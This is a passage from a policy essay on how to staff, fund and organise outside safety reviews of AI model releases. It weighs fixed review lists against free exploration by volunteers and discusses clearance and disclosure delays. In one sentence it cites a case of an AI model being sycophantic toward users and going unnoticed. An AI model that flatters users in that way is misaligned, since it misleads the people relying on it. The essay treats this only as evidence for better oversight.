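The scheme gets harder to staff as it grows. If 15 developers each released four models a year that needed a full review, the reviews would cost about $21 million a year. A levy of about $1.4 million a year on each developer could cover this, and would be considerably less than the FDA's fee for one drug application. But the reviews of severe risks would need about 72 full-time specialists, twice the 36 people in the EU unit. The other reviews would need 540 volunteers, each doing two a year.

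Reusing earlier results for models that have barely changed would reduce reviewers' workload. Otherwise the coordinator would have to pay for more of the shorter reviews, because 80 hours a year is a lot to ask of someone with another job. Employers could lend experts, as they do at the IETF, although a developer's staff should not review its competitors' unreleased models.

### The case against a fixed list

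A reviewer who works only from a list can't discover that the list is incomplete, so an assignment scheme could lead the whole industry to overlook a problem, as OpenAI overlooked sycophancy. The EU code requires open-ended testing, but only as part of assessing a risk the developer has already identified. Such testing may reveal a new kind of cyberattack but miss a harm that fits no existing category.

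The coordinator could set aside some paid time for reviewers to explore whatever they like. In the example, adding 10% to the specialists' hours would provide 192 hours per release for about $29,000. Even if most of that time produced nothing, one new item on the list could lead to reviews of every later model.

A mandate would give companies a reason to examine the risks it lists, but it might also give them an excuse to ignore others. Once a developer has paid for the 24 required reviews, its managers may see no reason to pay for another. Specialists who enjoy looking for unfamiliar problems may spend their time filling in forms instead, or leave.

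This is a serious drawback, but its size is hard to estimate. Researchers could compare how many new types of failure outsiders reported before and after the EU's rules became enforceable, although better models and tools would complicate the comparison. In the meantime, the coordinator should keep the required reviews short where possible and remove items that no longer produce useful information.

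Secrecy also limits who can be assigned in practice. Few people have both the expertise and the clearance to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and many of them may have worked for the developers. If only four people qualify, rotating among them offers little independence, especially if two have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. Developers also have good reasons not to show an unreleased model to hundreds of volunteers. Reviews before launch may therefore have to be assigned to a small cleared group, with the wider pool starting on release day.

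Publishing the record could also help attackers. If it shows that nobody has tested a model's safeguards against hacking, they would know where to try first. The coordinator could inform the regulator immediately and delay publishing dangerous gaps for 30 business days, the limit the EU code normally sets on delaying evaluators' findings. After that, the record should show that a gap exists, even if it leaves out the details. Otherwise a developer could hide that it never arranged a review.

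### What volunteers add when they choose freely

Volunteers who ignore the list can find risks that nobody considered when writing it. At DEF CON in 2024, a policy researcher raised a question about legal advice that nobody had assigned and that a coordinator might not have thought of. People also use models in languages, jobs and family situations that no central list could fully describe.

Free exploration can also test the quality of assigned reviews. If a hobbyist finds a serious failure within an hour in an area that a specialist has marked as examined, the coordinator should find out why the specialist missed it. Repeated misses would be a good reason to change the test or remove the specialist from the register.

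The scheme therefore needs a way to receive unsolicited reports, and time to read them. If a release drew 100 such reports and each took half an hour to sort, triage would take 50 hours, or about two extra hours per owner. At curl's recent rate of more than one report a day, those hours would be used up in about three months.
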